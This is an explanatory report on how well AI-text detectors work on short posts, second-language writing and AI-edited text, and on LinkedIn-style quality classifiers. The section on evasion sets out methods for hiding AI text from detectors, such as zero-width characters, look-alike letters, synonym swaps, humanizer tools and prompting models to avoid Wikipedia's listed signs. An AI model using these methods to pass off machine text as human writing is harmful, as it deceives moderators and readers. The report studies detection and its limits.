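Detectors work less well on short texts because there is less evidence in them. In a 40-word comment, a few unusual words can change the average predictability a lot. A large share of forum posts are that short.

Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of short product reviews and 2.5% of short restaurant reviews, compared with less than 1% of reviews of all lengths. GPTZero missed 10% of Claude Opus 4's short blog posts and 44% of its short news passages, though there were apparently only nine of the latter. Originality.ai rejected some of the short passages without scoring them.

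Open-source detectors can fail in opposite directions on short texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary human documents, then cut the texts to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, caught 32% of the shortened AI texts, down from 72% at full length, but still flagged very few human ones. RADAR, a trained classifier, caught 74%, up from 24%, because it flagged most short texts, including 61% of the human ones. Binoculars performed about the same at every length. Moderators who want to check comments therefore need error rates measured on comments, since a false positive rate measured on essays may be too low by a factor of 60.

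### A million posts

Suppose a site runs a detector over a million posts. The detector catches 95% of AI-generated posts and has a false positive rate of either 1% or 0.01%.

| AI share of posts | False positive rate | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Human share of flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 95,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
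| 1% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 1% |

If a site has 1 million human posts and 10,000 AI posts, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about 10,000 human posts. Catching more AI posts would hardly help, because half of the flagged posts would be human even if the detector caught every AI post. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would cut the number of wrongly flagged posts to about 100, which is why vendors compete over fractions of a percent that would seem trivial in most other uses of a classifier.

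The lower rate, however, comes from tests on texts of several hundred words. Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of human-written short reviews. If a detector had the same error rate on a site's short comments, it would flag 19,800 human-written comments along with the 9,500 AI-generated ones in the last case, and about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

The false-positive rate per post understates the risk to someone who posts often. If errors were independent, a person who writes 200 posts a year would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1%, and a 2% chance at a rate of 0.01%. But errors probably aren't independent, because detectors respond to style and people keep their style between posts. More likely, most members would never be falsely flagged, while a few would be flagged repeatedly. If the site treats repeated flags as proof, each new false flag will make those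 few look more guilty.

A site can reduce the harm from detector errors by matching the consequence of a flag to the strength of the evidence. A 9% error rate might be tolerable if a flag only sends a post to a moderator. But the moderator then has to decide what else counts as evidence, and a second detector trained on similar data may only repeat the first one's mistake.

### Text that a person wrote and a model rewrote

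The tests above mostly compare texts written entirely by a person with texts written entirely by a model. *ARB* (Authorship-Rewriting Benchmark; Perrone and Romano, 2026) also tests detectors on texts that a model has rewritten. For each of 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages), four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic and rewrote both that text and the human one. When rewriting, the models were told to keep the meaning but change the wording and sentence structure where possible. Perrone and Romano allowed each detector a 1% false positive rate.

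| Detector | Caught when a model wrote the text | Caught when the model rewrote its own text | Caught when a model rewrote a human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Rewriting alone doesn't hide AI text from these detectors, since they still caught most of what the models had written and then rewritten. Human text seems to keep some of its original features when a model rewords it. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the models changed human texts considerably more than their own. The models were also small, and the test included no commercial detectors, so larger models or a product like Pangram might give different results.

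A detector's error rate on AI-assisted text depends on how much assistance a site allows. Hacker News forbids AI-edited comments, so Binoculars would miss 85% of the violations there. On a forum that lets people polish their English with a model, the 15% it flags would be the mistakes.

Researchers haven't agreed on how much AI editing makes a human text count as AI-generated. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, any human text that has passed through a model counts as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. The detector Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on them. The best chatbots gave the same label as the benchmarks for 77% to 81% of these texts.

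A detector can estimate how much a model changed a text instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *MixDetect* (2026) scores every word, and gets an overall score by multiplying the share of the text a model edited by the intensity of the editing. A post with a fifth of its text rewritten at an intensity of 0.9 scores 0.18, and so does a post with nine tenths of its text lightly edited at an intensity of 0.2. A moderator can see from the word scores that the first post contains a largely machine-written paragraph, while the second has had its grammar tidied. The overall score rose when a model edited a text further, fell when people edited AI text, and barely moved when people edited each other's writing.

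Light AI editing is hard to measure because it leaves less of a pattern. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found some traces in word choice, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text. It also tested EditLens, a detector that scores each text from 0 to 1 and labels it human below 0.16, AI-generated above 0.63 and edited in between. A score is more informative than a single label, but a site that wants to ban AI-generated or AI-edited text still has to choose a cutoff.

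All of these methods examine the wording. Desai and colleagues also asked the chatbots whether a person or a model had come up with a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. When people had written up a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. A detector of AI prose should classify such a text as human, since a person wrote the wording. But forum readers who want other people's thinking might object more to an argument that someone took from a model and reworded than to an original argument whose grammar came from a model.

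### People writing in a second language

The most serious charge against detectors is that they discriminate against non-native writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, and 5.1% of the Americans'. All seven wrongly flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays.

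The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. People with a smaller vocabulary make more predictable word choices, so a detector that relies on perplexity can mistake their writing for a model's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), which includes the study, reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

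Newer tests suggest that the problem is specific to certain detectors. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by learners of English, and the same share of grammar-corrected versions of those essays. Pangram says its classifier flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, though this is again the vendor's own figure.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found the opposite pattern in perplexity, with learners' essays harder to predict than native speakers'. Grammatical mistakes make a text less predictable, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong, so the mistakes outweighed the effect of the learners' smaller vocabulary. None of the three kinds of detector they tried was systematically biased against learners. The type of text mattered far more. A simple classifier based on word frequencies wrongly flagged 9% of the learners' essays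 and 6% of the native speakers', but 80% of pre-ChatGPT thesis abstracts, which were unlike its training texts.

The best evidence from real use comes from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. In the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged almost nobody. Each applicant submitted five essays, so a false positive rate of 1% per essay would have flagged about 5% of applicants. They found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. They counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts, which makes false positives rarer, but a site filtering content could do the same.

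Some freely available detectors remain much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, taken from an editing company's records. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88% for RADAR and 100% for a detector that uses only the rank of each token among the model's predictions. The sample included no native speakers, so the study can't separate bias against non-native speakers from a general failure on academic prose.

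Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version edited by a native speaker. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the older manuscripts (32% instead of 25%), while a trained classifier called MAGE flagged fewer (8% instead of 17%). Humans wrote both versions, so the shifts came from style alone. There is therefore no general advice for authors worried about being flagged, since the same corrections raise the risk with one detector and lower it with another.

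The 2023 findings no longer describe the best detectors, but they are still a fair warning about the rest. A volunteer moderator who pastes a suspicious comment into the first free tool they find can't easily tell which kind they are using.

Even an unbiased detector would affect native and second-language writers differently. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If those flags were correct, the difference reflects who used AI, and people writing in a second language have the most to gain from using it. A site that bans AI-assisted writing will therefore penalise them more often, however accurate its detector is, so it should defend or change the rule instead of waiting for better software.

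### What a perfect detector would leave out

Even with a detector that never made a mistake, a site would know whether AI wrote a post but still wouldn't know if the post was any good.

Isley and colleagues had a language model grade admissions essays on seven qualities, including grammar and commitment to public service, and weighted the grades to match the judgements of five admissions officers. Average quality rose sharply once ChatGPT was available, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, with a smaller gain in substance. Yet each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after allowing for the rest of the application. The officers also rated essays they believed were AI-generated lower than the essays' measured quality would predict.

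A language model may overrate prose like its own, and its ratings matched the officers' well but not perfectly (a correlation of 0.7). The officers may also have had a good reason to mark the essays down, because an admissions essay is supposed to show what the applicant can do. Someone looking up how to fix a boiler isn't judging the author's ability, so a clearer text is better for that reader.

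How much a site would gain from a perfect detector depends on what share of its AI posts and what share of its human posts are worthless. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100,000 of a site's million posts are AI-generated, and that 80% of those are worthless, compared with 30% of the human posts. Deleting every AI post would remove 80,000 worthless posts and 20,000 useful ones. It would leave 270,000 worthless posts by people, more than three quarters of the original total. If nearly all AI posts were worthless and nearly all human posts were useful, the same policy would work very well. Without real percentages, a site that buys a detector can only guess how much it would improve quality.

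Researchers face the same difficulty when they use detectors to study the quality of information. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and used Pangram to check the pages the engines cited. About 16% of the cited pages were AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos consider this a risk to users because such pages may contain errors. But somebody still has to check what a cited page about vaccines says to find out whether it is right. Emi and Spero give the same advice about Pangram, their own product, and point out that people write disinformation too.

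## How text is altered to escape detectors

The best detectors rarely miss text that a model wrote in response to a plain request. But people can try to evade detection by editing the text before posting it or by asking the model to write differently. Some of these methods hardly work any more, while others defeat nearly every detector on some kinds of text.

### Odd characters, synonyms and paraphrase

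The crudest alterations are invisible to a reader. A text can contain zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen, or a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin one it resembles. Detectors process the underlying character codes, so these changes make their input very unusual. Shill and Nandi made such changes to both human-written and AI-generated documents and ran nine detectors on them. With zero-width characters added, one trained classifier caught none of the AI texts. A simple detector based on average predictability flagged 98% of the human texts, although its threshold was set to flag 1% of unaltered ones. Formatting can also leave invisible characters in an honest person's writing.

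A site can undo these changes by cleaning each post before scoring it. Removing the zero-width characters restored 97% of the documents exactly, and the simple detector's false positive rate fell back to 1%. Some detectors work without this cleaning. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *IDEALENS* that Pangram 4, the newest version, flagged all 1,500 AI texts containing zero-width spaces, while the open detector EditLens-3B flagged none.

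Cleaning a text can't restore words that have been replaced with synonyms. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document, the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. Statistical detectors like Binoculars look for probable words, and most of the replacements were less probable than the originals. Trained classifiers also learn from style, and the share caught by the two in the test fell much less, though they had caught only about a quarter of the AI texts before the replacements.

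Paraphrasing text with a second model was the standard way to defeat detectors in 2023. DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from that time, now lowers the detection rate of the Binoculars detector only from 74% to 68%. All nine detectors tested caught somewhat fewer texts after paraphrasing, but the paraphraser also leaves its own traces. Tools built specifically to evade detection work much better.

### Humanizers

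A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Pangram (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and found two main types. Some add spacing and punctuation mistakes and swap words one at a time, while others are language models trained to paraphrase in a human style. The company reported that its detector was more likely to catch more fluent rewrites, so at that time text that escaped detection tended to be less readable.

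In a test from about the same period, Pangram reported that GPTZero caught 35% of humanized texts and Binoculars caught 30%. Pangram's own detector caught 73%, and 94% after the company added humanized text to its training data. These figures come from a vendor testing its own product, and they measure how well a detector does on humanizers it has already studied.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each: one improved from the abstract alone, one improved with access to the full article, and one newly written from the article alone. They then ran everything through Undetectable AI, a commercial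 humanizer.

Pangram 3.2 missed 14% of the model's versions of the recent abstracts before humanizing and 97% afterwards. GPTZero missed 38% before and 96% afterwards. After humanizing, both detectors did about as badly on the older abstracts.

The same detectors often flagged abstracts that a model had only edited. When Gemini improved abstracts without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts before editing. Karr and colleagues conclude that someone who openly uses AI to improve their prose is more likely to be punished than someone who has a model write everything and then humanizes it.

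The comparison is fair only where the rules allow such editing. The edits were heavier than a grammar check, since the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes. Models may also have helped write some of the recent abstracts. Pangram flagged 15% of the recent abstracts before any editing, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. The older abstracts alone still support the conclusion.

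### Imitating a particular author

People can also ask for a particular style when they prompt the model. In its June 2026 test, Epoch AI gave each of three models five passages by a well-known blogger, fiction writer or scientist and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, though each detector missed at most 1% of the texts written from plain prompts. Pangram labelled several of the imitations it missed "Mixed", and counting those as caught would lower its miss rate to 6%.

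Genre affected the miss rate more than the choice of detector did. The three detectors missed only 1% to 5% of the imitated fiction but 24% to 29% of the imitated scientific prose. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scientists follow strict conventions, so a model may only need to copy those of the field to pass for a scientist. If so, detectors should miss more AI-generated text on a forum for technical answers than on a forum for short stories.

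### Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing"

Instead of examples to imitate, a model can be given a list of habits to avoid. Wikipedia volunteers wrote one such list for a different purpose, to help identify AI-generated articles. Their group, WikiProject AI Cleanup, which Ilyas Lebleu founded, has searched the encyclopaedia for these articles since late 2023. It tagged more than 500 for review, and in August 2025 it published the patterns it kept seeing, such as vague attributions and promotional adjectives, as a guide called "Signs of AI writing".

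In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen made Humanizer, a free plugin that tells Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to avoid 24 of the patterns listed in Wikipedia's guide to spotting AI writing. Slashdot's *Wikipedia's Guide to Spotting AI Is Now Being Used To Hide AI* (2026) quotes Chen as writing that, now that the list existed, "you can just tell your LLM to... not do that". *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide* reports that the plugin is supposed to update itself whenever the guide changes, so any new sign the volunteers publish would reach its users too.

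The plugin probably does little to hide AI text from detection software. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* tested it on a passage of about 50 words, and GPTZero still rated the result 100% AI. One short passage proves very little, but a trained classifier can learn from many more features than 24 listed habits. The plugin is more likely to fool human readers, who often rely on those habits.

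Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing tells editors "do not merely treat these signs as the problems to be fixed", because doing so could just make detection harder. The signs are useful because they can point to worse problems that are harder to see. Another copy of the guide adds that a polished text may show none of the surface signs and still have the deeper problems.

A Slashdot reader replied that the guide's examples sound like ordinary marketing copy, which should be cut anyway. That's clearly right for some of the signs. For example, the plugin's instructions change "nestled within the breathtaking region" to "a town in the Gonder region", which is an improvement whether a person or an AI wrote the original.

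Another of the plugin's examples, a more worrying one, replaces "Experts believe it plays a crucial role" with a phrase that begins "according to a 2019 survey by". Readers can see that the original has no source, but the replacement needs a real survey, and a model that doesn't have one may invent it. Ars Technica, which Slashdot quotes, found in limited testing that the plugin made the output more casual and less precise, and said it wouldn't improve factual accuracy.

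Wikipedia can still delete a page with invented references under its rule G15, even if the prose sounds natural, but someone has to look for those references. The charity Wiki Education reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that it ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of the charity's staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged text. According to the report, AI use isn't necessarily a problem if the content is accurate, since other editors can improve the style later.

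### Why the results conflict

Rajendhran and colleagues report more encouraging results for the best detectors. They tested detectors on AI-generated texts and altered versions of them from seven existing collections. On average, Pangram 4 caught 99.7% of the unaltered texts and 94.7% of the altered ones, while EditLens-3B caught 95.7% and 53.1%. The next table compares some of their results with those of the two earlier studies.

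| Alteration | Kind of text | Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable AI | Recent academic abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | 14% | 97% |
| Undetectable AI | Recent academic abstracts | GPTZero | 38% | 96% |
| Imitation of an author | Blogs, fiction and science | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 10% |
| StealthGPT (a humanizer) | Essays | Pangram 4 | 0.2% | 6% |
| StealthGPT | Essays | EditLens-3B | 5% | 95% |
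| Another humanizer | Peer reviews | Pangram 4 | 2% | 22% |

The obvious explanation is that Pangram has improved. Pangram (2026) lists better detection of humanized text among the changes in version 3.3, which followed the version Karr and colleagues used. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes version 4 as more robust to attacks than version 3.

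However, Rajendhran and colleagues also ran Pangram 4 on the humanized versions of Karr's older abstracts, and it labelled 91% of them human. About a quarter of the full set seem to be human-written abstracts that only the humanizer changed. Even if every abstract Pangram 4 flagged was one of the model's versions, it would have caught only about 12% of those. The 5-point average excludes this failure because Rajendhran and colleagues classified the abstracts as human ideas in AI prose, but it includes many weaker alterations, such as deleted characters.

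The humanizer and the genre therefore probably matter more than the detector's version. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used data from a public leaderboard that ran 11 commercial humanizers on 33 AI-written essays, blog posts, business emails and similar texts in October 2026. Seven commercial detectors gave WriteHuman's output an average 96% probability of being human, but Undetectable AI's output only 13%. Undetectable AI mostly failed on these more ordinary texts, although it had beaten two detectors almost completely on academic abstracts.

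Nobody has varied the genre, the humanizer's settings and its version one at a time, so it isn't clear which accounts for the difference. Genre is a good candidate, because formal academic prose was also the hardest genre for all three detectors in the Epoch AI test. A site that wants to know its miss rate would have to humanize some AI posts of the kind it receives, run its detector on them, and repeat the test when the popular tools change.

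### What humanizers do to the facts

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the rewritten texts stayed true to the originals. They wrote a program that extracts numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted phrases from a text, then looks for each one in the humanized version. Of the 33 source texts, 20 contained such details. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped such details in at least 35% of those 20 texts, and the worst two did so in 65%.

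Most of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks, and many of these were sample sentences or terms that could be reworded without harm. Even excluding quoted phrases, the tools altered a number or a name in 11% to 58% of the texts that contained one. A second AI system checked 31 of the alterations the program had reported and agreed with 26. The program also missed some real changes, such as when advice to rest for two to three days before a race became advice to take it easy the day before.

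Tools that evaded detectors better tended to preserve fewer details, but with only 11 tools this could easily be chance. HIX Bypass did fairly well on both counts, averaging a human score of 77% and altering numbers or names in only 11% of texts. Undetectable AI altered them in 32% of texts, and detectors still caught its output. An open humanizer that the researchers ran on American government texts kept at least 97% of the numbers and names, so humanizers don't inevitably damage these details.

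Humanizers can also remove much of a text's argument. Rajendhran and colleagues had a model outline essays before and after StealthGPT rewrote them, and only about 43% of the original points remained.

A site's ban on AI text can lower the quality of the AI text that gets through. If a detector would block an accurate model-written answer, the person posting it can give up, rewrite it themselves or run it through a humanizer, which takes less work than rewriting. The humanizer may introduce an error, such as a wrong number, that readers then see in the posted answer.

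### Detecting ideas instead of wording

Since humanizers mainly change wording, a detector that ignored wording might be harder to fool. Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to test something close to this. A language model reduces a document to a point-by-point outline of its content, and a classifier judges only the outline. They trained the classifier on outlines of about a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI. They also had a model paraphrase the training outlines so that the classifier couldn't learn from phrases left over from the original documents.

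IdeaLens mostly avoids the problem that Karr and colleagues found with edited writing. It flagged 8% of the older abstracts that a model had improved or written from scratch using the article, while Pangram 4 flagged 96%. In the reverse case, where 17 people wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories, IdeaLens flagged 68% and Pangram 4 flagged 8%.

IdeaLens did no better than Pangram against deliberate evasion. Its detection rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average across the various alterations. On essays rewritten by StealthGPT, it fell from 90% to 58%, probably because StealthGPT changes the points an essay makes as well as the wording. IdeaLens is also weaker on short texts, even unaltered ones. It caught 98% of AI-generated essays of at least 500 words but 77% of shorter ones.

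### Whether detection is impossible in principle

Humanizers exploit the weaknesses of particular detectors, and developers can try to fix those. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) made a more general argument in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* They proved a limit that applies to every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

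The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart human and model writing are. A model and people may produce texts from a given set at different rates, and TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets of texts. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV and can't exceed 1. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula for the limit. If TV is 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

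| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

An AUROC of 0.875 sounds respectable, but a site that accepts only 1% false positives would miss about half of the AI text.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) replied that the limit depends on how much text the detector sees. Unless the model writes exactly like people, small differences add up over a longer text or several texts from the same source, and the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing approaches 1. Suppose the TV for single posts is 0.5, and a detector flags 75% of AI posts and 25% of human ones, the largest gap possible at that TV. If an account has nine posts, all by a model or all by a person, and the detector's errors are independent, the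 majority of the nine verdicts will be right about 95% of the time.

In practice, errors on one person's posts probably go together, and many accounts mix their own writing with a model's.

Longer text helps a good detector. In tests by Rajendhran and colleagues, Pangram 4 caught 85% of humanized essays under 500 words and 99.9% of longer ones. EditLens-3B, however, caught 11% of the short essays and 1% of the long ones. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument concerns the best possible detector, and extra text doesn't help a detector that relies on the wrong features.

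The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is, so the pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV shrinking as models get better at writing like people. Rajendhran and colleagues had four models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, write stories from ordinary prompts. Pangram 4 flagged at least 99% of each model's stories, and it almost never flags human writing, so TV must still be close to 1 for such text. Detectors do have to keep up with new models, though. Another detector, which the researchers had trained on earlier web text, caught only 17% of Claude Fable 5.1's stories.

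Better models haven't automatically become harder to detect, perhaps because companies train chatbots to be helpful and clear and have little reason to make them write like a random person. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others which found that commercial detectors classify text from base models, which haven't had this training, as human. Someone who wants a small total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text may therefore be able to achieve it.

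Humanized text is harder to detect, but a detector's failure on it doesn't prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small, because a better detector might succeed. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 92 passages of American government prose and on humanized AI versions of them. The best was Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers. It caught 57% of the humanized versions at a threshold that gave 5% false positives. TV is at least the difference between those two rates, so it must be about 0.5 or more on these passages, and the humanizer hadn't made the texts indistinguishable from human writing. But at its ordinary threshold Jev called 24% of the human originals AI, far too many for a site to act on its results.

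## Classifiers that judge quality rather than origin

A site that mainly wants to know whether posts are worth reading can train a classifier to predict that. In principle, the classifier would demote a padded, human-written search-engine article that a perfect AI detector would let through, and keep an accurate AI summary that a ban would remove. Running an empty post through a humanizer shouldn't help it much, because it would still be empty. Reliable training examples are hard to get, though, because people disagree about which texts are good.

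### From editors' labels to a score

The site first writes down what it counts as worthless. Several editors then read each post in a sample and label it according to that definition. The classifier gives every post a probability of being worthless, and the training program adjusts it to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log(probability the classifier gave to the editor's label)

If an editor called a post worthless and the classifier had put the chance of that at 80%, the penalty is 0.22. If the classifier had put it at 10%, the penalty is 2.30. After many corrections to reduce these penalties, the classifier can score posts that no editor has seen, and the site shows the posts it rates as probably worthless to fewer people.

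If three out of five editors call a post worthless, the classifier's average penalty over their five labels is smallest when it outputs 60%. A well-trained classifier therefore estimates the share of editors who would reject a post, not how bad the post is. A post that every editor finds slightly too dull can get a higher rejection score than one that most of them hate and the rest love.

Adding editors makes the majority verdict more consistent. If each editor independently gives the label that most editors would give 75% of the time, a majority vote of three editors gives that label 84% of the time, and a vote of five gives it 90% of the time. These percentages measure only agreement among editors, and a team that has learned the same definition can agree perfectly and still reject posts that readers find useful.

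### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn announced a system of this kind in May 2026. Laura Lorenzetti, a LinkedIn vice president, defined AI slop as low-effort, AI-generated content that may sound polished but lacks "unique perspective or substance", according to TechRadar's *LinkedIn is finally set to crack down on AI slop*. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that editors and content managers used detailed definitions to label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people labelling each post. CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) reports that many of the people who now train the model are former journalists. LinkedIn leaves flagged posts up but stops recommending them to strangers, so they mostly reach the author's connections and followers.

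LinkedIn's definition covers both origin and quality, but the editors' labels cover only quality. If a manager writes a post full of platitudes without AI, it falls outside the definition but is still plainly generic. Demoting it may be right for the feed. However, SiliconANGLE reports that LinkedIn also privately warns members when it thinks they are using AI too heavily, and that warning would be false in her case.

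A quality classifier can also penalise good posts for their phrasing. LinkedIn named "it's not X, it's Y" as one of the patterns it would target, according to The Next Web. If most posts labelled generic contain that phrase and few original ones do, a classifier can reduce its training error by learning the phrase, which is much easier than learning to recognise substance. It would then demote an engineer's useful account of a failed project because of one sentence.

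Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* remarks that the company has shared few details of how it detects slop. The one performance figure it has given is that, in early tests, the system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. The most natural reading is that it caught 94% of generic posts. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 posts are generic and 7,000 are original:

| Original posts wrongly suppressed | Generic posts caught | Original posts suppressed | Share of suppressed posts that are original |
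|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,820 | 70 | 2% |
| 10% | 2,820 | 700 | 20% |
| 50% | 2,820 | 3,500 | 55% |

LinkedIn could truthfully report 94% in every row, and a system that suppressed every post on the site would score 100%. LinkedIn hasn't published the false positive rate needed to interpret the 94%, as both The Next Web and The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* point out.

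The company may also have meant that 94% of the posts it flagged were generic. In that case few authors were wrongly flagged, but the system might have flagged only 100 posts and missed nearly all the slop. Or it may have meant that the system labelled 94% of all posts correctly, which would be 600 mistakes in this example. If all 600 were original posts, about 9% of original posts would have lost their reach. In each case, "correctly" presumably means in agreement with LinkedIn's own editors.

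Errors in such a system are hard to discover once it is running. When LinkedIn keeps a post within the author's network, strangers never see it, so LinkedIn can't learn from their reactions that the classifier was wrong. The people who do see it know the author and may be kinder than strangers. A wrong verdict also harms someone who has just joined much more than a consultant with 20,000 followers, because the newcomer depends on recommendations to be read at all.

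### Learning from readers

Besides learning from the labelled posts, the system identifies patterns in how members engage with posts, Lorenzetti told Entrepreneur. That is risky because engagement may favour the posts that LinkedIn wants to demote. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) links AI writing to more engagement. Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, told CNN that people who have a chatbot write their posts often find that the posts perform poorly. But Roth was describing members who came to his team to complain, and LinkedIn now demotes posts like theirs, so poor performance may reflect the demotion rather than readers' dislike.

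LinkedIn also trains the system on reports from its "Seems like AI slop" button, which are noisier labels than the editors'. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reviews on a book marketplace, found that readers were using "AI-generated" as a general criticism of formulaic writing, whether or not AI wrote it. Some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, although people who use chatbots a lot associate AI with flawless grammar. If LinkedIn's members use the word "slop" as loosely, their reports may be poor evidence that a model wrote a post but fairly good evidence that the post is tiresome, which is more useful for training a quality classifier.

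LinkedIn has a separate classifier for comments, based on their wording and on how fast and how often an account posts them. The company is also targeting "attention-bait videos", such as footage of construction accidents with generic safety advice attached, which can be made without AI. Lorenzetti described these videos as doing what AI slop does in a more visual way, which suggests that LinkedIn objects to a lack of substance rather than to the use of AI.

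### Attempts to measure slop

A written definition is easier to apply if it divides "worthless" into parts. To find these parts, Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology what makes a text slop. They grouped the answers into seven features:

| Theme | Features |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Density (how much the text conveys for its length), relevance |
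| Quality of the information | Factual errors, bias |
| Style | Structure (repetition, templates), coherence, tone |

The copy-editors in the study judged each text as a whole and marked the passages that showed these problems. All seven features made a verdict of slop more likely, but their importance depended on the kind of text. In news articles, the editors objected to poor coherence, thin or irrelevant content, bias and the wrong tone. In short answers to search queries, factual errors and bad structure mattered most. A single classifier for a whole site would blur such differences, since bad posts on a cookery forum have different problems from bad posts on a tax forum.

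The editors barely agreed on the overall verdict, but they agreed more on some of the features. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 on whether a text contained factual errors and 0.55 on density, but only 0.24 on relevance, which was the strongest predictor of the overall verdict. A site that kept only the features on which its editors agreed would have more consistent labels, but would leave out much of what makes people call a text slop.

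Shaib and colleagues also gave three language models the editors' guide and asked them for the same verdicts. GPT-5's clearest fault was that it was too lenient, calling 8% of the texts slop, compared with 34% for the editors. It caught only 12% of the texts that the editors had called slop, and agreed with them no more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.01). The other two models did no better. However, GPT-5 predicted the editors' verdicts about as well as they predicted one another's.

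GPT-5 seemed to do better when Shaib and colleagues asked it about one feature at a time. It marked at least one passage in 80% of news articles, and the editors did so in 82%. Its precision was 81% and its recall 83%. A program that marked four in five articles at random would get nearly the same figures, though Shaib and colleagues interpret them as broad agreement on which articles contain slop. GPT-5 also mostly highlighted different words from the editors.

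The models in that test are more than a year old. Chatbots have since become very good at recognising AI text, but that doesn't mean they have become good at recognising slop.

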